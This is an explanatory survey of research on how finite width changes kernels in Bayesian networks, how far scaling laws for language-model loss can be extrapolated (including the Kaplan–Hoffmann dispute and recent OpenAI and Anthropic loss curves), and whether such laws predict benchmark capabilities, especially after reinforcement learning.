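Kernel theories need the kernel as an input, but a separate line of work predicts how finite width changes the kernel in Bayesian networks. It holds n/m, the number of samples divided by the width, constant, whereas the ordinary infinite-width limit sets this ratio to zero. Li and Sompolinsky developed this approach for deep linear networks in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020), and *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) extended it to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

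In the simplest version, finite width multiplies the infinite-width kernel K by a single number Q. If the assumed label noise is negligible, Q minimizes

Q − ln Q + (n/m)(ln Q + s/Q).

Here s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n compares the size of the labels y with their expected size under the infinite-width prior. The sum of the first two terms is smallest at Q = 1, the infinite-width value, and the sum of the terms in brackets is smallest at Q = s. As n/m grows, the Q that minimizes the whole expression moves from 1 towards s. For s = ¼, it is 0.99 when n/m = 0.01, 0.50 when n/m = 1 and 0.34 when n/m = 2.5.

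Rescaling the kernel by a factor Q leaves the average prediction unchanged, because Q cancels, but multiplies the variance of the predictions by Q. In fully connected networks with a single output, finite width therefore mostly changes how much predictions vary between networks drawn from the posterior.

In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to deep nonlinear networks with an approximation that is exact only for linear ones. They compared it with networks of width 200 and up to about ten hidden layers, on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on artificial data. For each setting, they drew about ten million successive, and therefore correlated, samples from the posterior. The theory used only the training data, the architecture and the prior, not measurements from the sampled networks, so this is a harder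 test than Wei and colleagues' test with trained kernels.

The infinite-width prediction was often badly wrong. The new theory explained 95–99% of the squared difference between that prediction and the sampled networks, so its typical error was still about 10–22% as large as the infinite-width theory's. In some experiments, the finite-width and infinite-width curves crossed as depth increased. A first correction proportional to depth can't produce such a crossing, so the new theory captured more than the next term in an expansion.

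The predictions failed in two ways when both depth and n/m were large. On artificial Gaussian data with n/m = 2.5, the theory's error grew gradually with depth. In ReLU networks with six or more layers, trained on CIFAR-10 at the same ratio and with little assumed noise, training and test errors dropped sharply below the predicted curve. This drop became more pronounced in larger networks with the same n/m, so it isn't a correction that vanishes in the limit. Four sampling algorithms gave consistent results.

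The sampler first settled on a plateau that matched the theory, sometimes for millions of steps, and then moved to a better solution. A shorter experiment would have seemed to confirm the theory. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), training algorithms can also get stuck in inferior solutions when networks learn from random target networks, although in that case the theory predicts those solutions.

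The theory may predict the error correctly without describing what the network has learned. Baglioni and colleagues also tested feature-learning scaling on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The theory predicted the test error well using a rescaled version of the original kernel, but the network's representations had separated into two clear groups, one for each class. For convolutional networks, the theory replaces Q with a matrix that can weight parts of an image differently, and it reproduced much of the change in individual predictions.

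Theories that follow the representations directly are much harder to solve, because they keep a full n × n matrix for each layer. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, instead use rough scaling arguments to predict how much data and width a network needs before particular features appear. These arguments reproduce several known exponents but don't give whole learning curves. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) tests a simplified theory on networks of width 512 learning sparse parity, a task whose answer depends on a combination of a few input bits. The theory predicts when feature learning starts but substantially underestimates how much that learning then reduces test error.

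The ratios in these experiments are also tiny compared with those of large models. A language model of width 12,288 trained on a trillion tokens would have n/m of about 80 million, compared with 2.5 in the main experiments on fully connected networks. Holding n/m constant as width grows also makes n an ever smaller fraction of the number of parameters, which grows as m². A limit in which n grows as m² would be closer to how developers train language models, but Baglioni and colleagues expect it to be extremely difficult to analyze for real data.

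## How far can a scaling law for loss be extrapolated?

Theorists can't yet calculate how a large language model's loss depends on its size and training data, so developers fit a formula to small training runs and extrapolate it. If the training recipe stays the same and the small runs are well tuned, the forecast is usually within a few percent of the actual loss at about ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit. At much larger scales, the forecast depends mainly on the irreducible loss, which small runs barely constrain. A formula fitted to one recipe also can't predict the loss from a better recipe.

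### The standard formula

The most widely used scaling law for language models is

L = E + A/d^a + B/n^b.

Here L is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the irreducible loss. A/d^a is the extra loss from having only d parameters, and B/n^b is the extra loss from training on only n tokens.

For published training runs on C4, a large collection of web text, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives E = 1.903, A = 432.6, a = 0.3362, B = 5,360 and b = 0.3868. With these constants, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.90 + 0.41 + 0.56 = 2.87. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the predicted loss is 2.32.

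Training takes roughly C = 6dn arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when aA/d^a = bB/n^b, which has three consequences:

- The best number of parameters grows as C^(b/(a+b)), here C^0.53.
- The best number of tokens grows as C^(a/(a+b)), here C^0.47.
- The reducible loss, L − E, falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), here C^(−0.18). Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of it.

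Researchers fit the five constants by minimizing the gaps between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They typically use the Huber loss, which squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs don't dominate the fit as they would if every gap were squared. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so they repeat it from many starting points. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) also describes two methods that find the best model size more directly. One trains models of fixed sizes on varying numbers of tokens, and the other compares models of different sizes at the same compute budget.

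### Why a close fit can fail

Suppose the true loss is 1.7 + 2x^(−0.15), where x is compute relative to the smallest run. A researcher who leaves out the irreducible loss of 1.7 fits a pure power law through the runs at x = 1 and x = 100. The fit misses the run between them by only 1.5%.

| Compute x | True loss | Pure power law | With E, middle run measured 1% high | With E, middle run measured 1% low |
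|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 3.16 | 3.15 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 1.97 | 2.06 | 2.32 |
| 100,000 | 2.06 | 1.69 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

At x = 100,000 the power law predicts a loss of 1.69, which no amount of compute can reach because it is below the irreducible loss. The error is much larger when measured in compute. Reaching a loss of 2.0 takes about 310,000 times the compute of the smallest run, but the power law predicts about 8,200 times.

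Including E gives the formula the right form but makes the fit very sensitive to noise. The last two columns come from fitting E, the coefficient and the exponent to the runs at x = 1, 10 and 100, with a 1% error in the middle one. The true value of E is 1.70, but the estimate is 0.88 if the middle run is too high and 2.07 if it is too low. Both curves are within 3% of the truth at x = 1,000, but at x = 100,000 the first is 11% too low and the second is 8% too high. More runs would average out random errors, but not an error that affects all the small runs in the same direction.

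### Kaplan against Hoffmann

The best-known dispute about scaling laws involved errors of this second kind. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) concluded that the best number of parameters for a training compute budget C grows as C^0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) put the exponent at about 0.5. If compute increases 1,000 times, the first rule implies 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the data, while the second implies 32 times the parameters and 32 times the data.

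Developers initially followed the first rule. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, and it outperformed much larger models. Researchers often call the standard formula the Chinchilla law.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy in 2024 to differences in how the two teams counted parameters, warmed up the learning rate and tuned their models. The paper also cites Pearce and Song's finding that such choices matter most in small models.

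Parameter counting shows how this can change the slope of a trend. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layer, which has m parameters per vocabulary token in a transformer of width m. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a transformer of width 256 and depth 4 has about 13 million embedding parameters and 3 million others. At width 4,096 and depth 32, it has 0.2 billion embedding parameters and 6.4 billion others. From the smaller model to the larger one, the count without embeddings grows about 2,000-fold, while the full count grows about 420-fold.

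Warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, can have a similar effect. A warm-up of 3,000 steps is a tiny part of a long run but can take up most of a short one. This raises the loss of large models that train briefly, so the best model size appears too small at small compute budgets and seems to grow too quickly as the budget increases. Using the same learning rate and batch size at every scale can also distort the trend, because the settings may suit some sizes better than others. These effects fade in large models, but extrapolating a line fitted to small ones assumes that they persist.

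Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways, but the constants they published for the standard formula disagreed with the other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure and fitted the formula again. The exponent b rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and E from 1.69 to 1.82. They also noted that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

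A formula can predict loss fairly well and still give a poor estimate of how best to divide compute between model size and training data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the two sets of constants give losses within about 2% of each other. But at Chinchilla's compute budget, the published constants put the optimum at over 90 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones put it at about 18, close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

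### Scaling laws from very small models

The dispute made many researchers wary of small experiments, and many thought that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reviewed the literature in *(Mis)Fitting* and warned that the equation, the training setup and the optimizer can each change the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it.

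Lourie and colleagues argue that the problem is mostly poor tuning. They fitted the standard formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validated it on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested it on models with 268 million. At each size, they tried many random configurations of the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust.

With 4 configurations per scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate reliably, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. The law was accurate only with 256.

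Small models need this much tuning because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that four random tries include such a configuration is therefore about 28% for the small model and 73% for the larger one. Researchers who make the same few tries at every size will tend to underestimate how well their small models can perform, and so overestimate how much size helps.

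The number of hyperparameters that effectively matter also fell as models grew, eventually to one. With γ such hyperparameters, the expected gap between the best of M random configurations and the optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). Doubling M cuts the gap by 75% when γ = 1 but by only 29% when γ = 4.

Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each. This can be reconciled with the explanation of the Kaplan–Hoffmann dispute, because different counts can all predict loss well while giving different exponents for the best model size. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the mean squared error on the test models. Requiring a and b to be equal slightly reduced the test error but increased the validation error.

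Learning-rate decay was the most valuable refinement. With a high learning rate, the parameters keep bouncing around a minimum, and lowering the rate towards the end of training lets them settle. Decay reduced the test error by 98%, which makes the typical miss about seven times smaller. The law was still recognizable without decay, but no law could be fitted with too few configurations.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. It found that forecasts improved substantially when the fit included losses from intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training) as well as final losses. However, a checkpoint saved before the learning rate has decayed has a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens, which complicates this approach. *Practical Scaling Laws* avoids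 this problem by holding the learning rate constant during the main run and branching off short runs in which it decays, so one long run provides the losses of several finished models.

The guide also found that scaling laws seem to have fewer degrees of freedom than their formulas have parameters. Families of models often scale so similarly that researchers can use exponents from other families to predict a new family's loss from a single training run. This could save a lot of compute, but it is riskiest for unusual architectures, where a forecast would be most useful. Losses also vary enough between random seeds that several small runs are sometimes more informative than one large run.

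Tuning doesn't remove the statistical limits on extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely, much as in the three-run example above. The successful test was at 268 million parameters, which is only eight times the largest size in the fit, or roughly 60 times the compute if data grow in proportion to parameters.

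Lourie and colleagues showed how this can affect a design decision by comparing two kinds of transformer. Normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, can come before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Developers settled on pre-norm years ago because it is easier to train, and it also did better over the range of sizes tested. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the predicted loss of post-norm fell below that of pre-norm at some larger scale, but when both designs shared one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. The predicted winner at large scale thus depended on the irreducible loss, which was the constant estimated least accurately from the small runs.

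Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend comparing designs at scales near the data and using several diagnostics instead of relying on the extrapolated loss. Such experiments take fairly little compute, since 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters use about as much as one run at a billion.

### Choosing the formula

The standard formula adds the effects of model size and data, so it assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) tested this on Farseer, a published set of 404 training runs of models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, and found that extra parameters helped more when there were more tokens. The standard formula was accurate in the middle of the range but wrong by several percent for large models trained on little data and small models trained on a lot.

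The older formula from Kaplan and colleagues does let size and data interact, but it has no irreducible loss, so it predicts a loss of zero at unlimited scale. Videau and colleagues combined the two:

L = E + (A/d^a + B/n^b)^k.

With k = 1 this is the standard formula. They compared it with that formula and with the more complicated Farseer law, fitting all three the same way. The table gives the average percentage error on runs with larger models and more data than any in the fit. SK-Grid is their own set of runs, whose held-out models used about ten times the compute of the largest run on the main grid. For the "cheap runs" columns, they fitted the formulas to only the smallest models and the shortest training runs.

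| Formula | Farseer data, full fit | Farseer data, cheap runs | SK-Grid, full fit | SK-Grid, cheap runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| Farseer | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Skaling | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The extra exponent clearly helps on SK-Grid and in the low-compute fits. But with a full fit to the Farseer data, the three formulas are almost equally accurate. This is surprising because *Predictable Scale (Part II)* (2025), which introduced the Farseer law, reported that the standard formula's extrapolation error was 433% higher than the Farseer law's. *Practical Scaling Laws* reproduced Farseer's strong extrapolation, so the ranking seems to depend on the fitting procedure and the choice of held-out runs. In Videau and colleagues' comparison, the Farseer law's error varied much more between repeated fits than the other formulas' errors did.

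Here too, formulas that predict similar losses imply very different ratios of tokens to parameters. At the compute budgets of the largest current models, the best ratios under the standard and Skaling formulas differ by a factor of 100. Videau and colleagues found that Skaling's ratio was closer to measurements, but such a large difference at scales where nobody has run sweeps is a good reason to distrust both formulas.

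The standard formula also fails at the other end of the scale. With the C4 constants above, its data term alone is about 26 for a model trained on a million tokens. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. *Practical Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h),

where L₀ is the loss of uniform guessing and h is a sum of three terms. The first falls with model size, the second falls with the total number of examples seen, and the third represents overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks with the number of distinct examples. When h is small and the model sees each example once, this is close to the standard formula. When the model repeats its data, the formula allows for a size beyond which larger models do worse.

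*Practical Scaling Laws* compared this new formula with five earlier ones on nine datasets, including five published collections of language-model runs. For each dataset, it held out about 10% of the runs, in one test those that used the most compute and in another those with the most data. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and in those its error was typically about two-thirds of the best competitor's. On the runs that used the most compute in the five published collections, the standard formula's typical error ranged from about 2% to 10%. It did much worse on the four sets of experiments with repeated data, as expected, because it doesn't distinguish new examples from repeated ones.

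One of the five competitors was a broken power law, in which the exponent changes smoothly from one value to another at one or more fitted points. It has three constants plus three more for each break, so it can follow curves that bend or even turn upward, but small runs can't reveal a break beyond their range. If the exponent in the example above fell from 0.15 to 0.05 at x = 1,000, runs up to x = 100 would look almost identical, but the loss at x = 100,000 would be 2.26 instead of 2.06. Changing the formula can't prevent this error, but adding one larger run might.

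### A law for one recipe or a trend over time?

All these fits hold the training recipe fixed. *Practical Scaling Laws* states that its constants apply to one architecture, data distribution and training procedure. By contrast, a company's successive models differ in both recipe and amount of compute.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published such a record, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed comparing AI developers by the log-perplexity of their base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss L (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Here it is measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

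In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the three years before that change and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

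A single scaling law can't produce this pattern if compute grows by the same factor every year. The reducible loss would then shrink by the same fraction every year, so each year's fall would be smaller than the last. Either compute started to grow much faster, the training recipe improved, or the measurements are misleading.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that a combination of the first two is "the null hypothesis to beat" and that METR should have included it. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and quickly trained several larger models on computing power it already had. A senior OpenAI executive had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 are also enough for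 a large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened.

The earlier part of the record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So well before the apparent break, OpenAI could reach a lower loss by training a bigger model.

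Recipe improvements can also be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and better model designs the same effect as 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so their combined effect equalled that of roughly 44 times the compute. Patel and Han had to compare the models by benchmark scores instead of loss because the training data differed, and they caution that better data might help large models less.

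The benefit of a new recipe may depend on scale, which makes a law fitted to the old one even less useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new recipe saves 9% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but 75% at 10²⁵. If the old recipe's reducible loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.15), the new one's would fall as about C^(−0.167). Detecting this difference in small runs would require very precise measurements.

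There are also some doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz himself thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens contain 5% more characters on average, an equally good model has a 5% higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it wouldn't explain a fall that began nearly two years later.

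Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Anthropic's loss also fell over time, but for either company, a plot of loss against date doesn't show how much of the drop came from better training recipes and how much from larger runs.

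Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. That would help, but Davidson describes an even better test, which is to train a model with the new recipe on the old compute budget, then use the old recipe's scaling law to calculate how much compute the old recipe would have needed for the same result. In Davidson's illustration, a company improves its recipe while increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new recipe appears to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At the old budget, the reduction is only a factor of 2.5, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from using the new recipe at a larger scale.

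## Can scaling laws predict capabilities as well as loss?

A scaling law for loss forecasts how well a model will predict text, but people usually want to know what the model will be able to do. On some familiar benchmarks, researchers can forecast a larger model's accuracy to within a few percentage points if the training data and test format stay the same. On many other tasks, accuracy follows no trend reliable enough to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning after pretraining further weakens the connection between loss and capabilities, because it can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

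### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. Researchers first use a scaling law to forecast the large model's loss from its training compute. They then fit a second curve, from loss to accuracy on a task, and read off the accuracy at the forecast loss. The second curve is often a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀))).

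Here L₀ is the loss at which the model gets half the questions right, and s sets the steepness of the curve. Near L₀, an error in the loss causes an error in accuracy s/4 times as large. In the table, L₀ and the forecast loss are both 2.00, so the forecast accuracy is always 50%.

| Actual loss | Error in the loss forecast | Actual accuracy, s = 4 | Actual accuracy, s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 4.8% too low | 40% | 2% |
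| 2.05 | 2.4% too low | 45% | 12% |
| 2.02 | 1.0% too low | 48% | 31% |
| 1.98 | 1.0% too high | 52% | 69% |
| 1.95 | 2.6% too high | 55% | 88% |
| 1.90 | 5.3% too high | 60% | 98% |

An error of 2.4% would be a good result for a loss forecast at ten times the compute of the fitted runs. That error shifts accuracy by 5 points on the gentle curve but by 38 points on the steep one.

The second curve can also be wrong. Suppose s is 40 and all the small models have losses above 2.2. They will get fewer than one question in 2,000 right whether L₀ is 2.0 or 1.8, so we can't tell from their scores which value is correct. But at a loss of 1.9, the predicted accuracy is 98% if L₀ is 2.0 and 2% if L₀ is 1.8.

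### How often do scores follow a smooth trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether each task's score was linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. This held for only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

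Even a smooth trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

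The two comparisons used the same models and scores and differed only in the horizontal axis. The results probably differ because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A C4 model needs greater general ability to match a RedPajama model's loss on code, so its scores look high for that loss.

The trend also depends on the test setup. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed different trends there. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in the second study, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses.

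The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might become predictable with better experiments. Poor tuning, which can hide a scaling law even for loss, could account for some of the noise. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. The 46 tasks also aren't a random sample of everything a model might do, so 39% is not a general success rate. But the figure is strong evidence that researchers need to check each task for a trend before extrapolating.

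### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the claim that task scores are unreliable. They leave out the intermediate loss and fit accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

Each benchmark has its own A and α. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 20%, a model with a tenth of the compute scores 4%, and successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score from 20% to 45%, 67% and 82%. Two constants are therefore enough to produce an S-shaped curve. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

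They ran 130 training experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | Average error (percentage points) | Error relative to actual score |
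|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a continuation | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| LBPP | Writing harder programs | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| GSM8K | School math problems | 5.6 | 9.7% |

Performance on the science questions was easiest to predict. The prediction error for LBPP is small in percentage points only because the models solved so few of its problems.

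A broken power law, whose exponent can change partway, was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks but slightly less accurate on average. So the evidence that these scores are predictable is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct method with two versions of the two-step method. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and the two-step versions by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the loss forecast, which the second step amplifies. On ARC-Challenge, a two-step fit matched the small runs better than the broken power law did, but extrapolated less accurately. They describe the comparison as covering all the benchmarks, but the average reported for the direct formula matches its average on just five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison provides little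 evidence about math or programming.

This only partly addresses the 39% result, because the study covers just 12 popular benchmarks and the fit excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. When they trained models on C4 alone, only eight of the 12 benchmarks rose more than ten points above chance, and math and code stayed near chance. The formula worked on those eight, but a forecast made with one data mixture wouldn't have applied to the other.

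A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation. The paper cites a much longer one by OpenAI, which forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval from runs that used as little as a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was impressively accurate, but it was for an average over many problems, and performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

### Comparing models from different families

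An observational scaling law compares existing models, so it needs no new training runs. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2024 example by Ruan and colleagues, who inferred a few hidden capability variables and measured scale with these instead of compute. This helps because different developers can get very different results from the same amount of compute.

The method can predict scores on a hard task from scores on easier ones. But for a model that has not been trained yet, researchers must first forecast the hidden variables from compute, so the prediction is again subject to the errors of a two-step forecast.

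*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to compare models over long periods. A single benchmark can't do this, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The paper puts many benchmarks on one scale by assigning each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarizes what existing models can do, but does not by itself forecast what a larger training run will produce.

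### Does the choice of metric explain the failures?

Some sudden jumps come from the way researchers score a task. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct. If each token is independently correct with probability p, the expected score is p¹⁰, which can stay near zero while p improves steadily and then rise sharply. Taking logarithms removes this effect, because −ln(p¹⁰) is ten times −ln p. If −ln p follows a power law in compute, the negative log of the score follows one with the same exponent. This may partly explain why the direct formula works for log accuracy, though the paper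 doesn't offer a mechanism.

But the metric can't explain every failure. Taking the logarithm of a score can straighten its curve but can't make a falling score rise. Multiple-choice scores can fall even while a model assigns more probability to the right answer. For example, if the right answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong answer's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model's loss on the right answer improves but its choice becomes wrong. Lourie and colleagues also cite evidence that some jumps persist under other metrics. The reversals between validation texts don't result from how the task is scored.

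### Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Models trained on the same data often get the same scores if they have the same pretraining loss, even when they differ in number of parameters or training tokens. Lourie and colleagues cite three studies that found this pattern. A small model trained for a long time could therefore match a larger one trained briefly. This makes the second step of the two-step method possible, because researchers need only one curve from loss to accuracy instead of a separate one for each model size.

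In one of the three studies, Du and colleagues also attributed sudden jumps in ability to loss thresholds. If an ability appears only below a certain loss, experiments with models above that loss can't show where the threshold is.

The training data have to stay the same for loss to predict capabilities, because the loss is an average over different kinds of text. Suppose the test text is half prose and half code. A model with a loss of 2.4 on prose and 1.0 on code has an average of 1.7, and so does one with 2.0 on prose and 1.4 on code. We would expect the first to write better code. Models trained on the same mixture tend to improve on prose and code together, so their average loss is a much better guide to their abilities.

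Even then, someone has to find out which capabilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at what point on OpenAI's loss curve.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining is now only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. As Kaplan explains, pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so it can't reflect any ability that RL adds.

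Kaplan illustrated the problem with models that have similar losses but very different capabilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scores below both o1 and o3. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost equal loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

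The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group behind the original index, the internal version adds many private benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public one. Still, Epoch AI's score for o3 is similar, at 147. On the public index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the two scales are similar, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

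*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to RL. The comparison can't isolate RL's effect, though, because o3 also writes out long reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI notes that RL, reasoning tokens and the computation used for each answer all increased at about the same time. Three of its four capability measures accelerated during that period. The exception is based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions.

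The timing at different companies provides some further evidence. In a comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up because it began using RL on a large scale. However, the data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from coding agents.

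Pretraining loss is still relevant. Kaplan says that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and Pachocki argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. On that view, pretraining loss measures the intelligence that RL builds on. But forecasting a finished model's strength also requires predicting how much RL will add, which a scaling law for pretraining loss can't do.

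### Why did loss speed up when the indices didn't?

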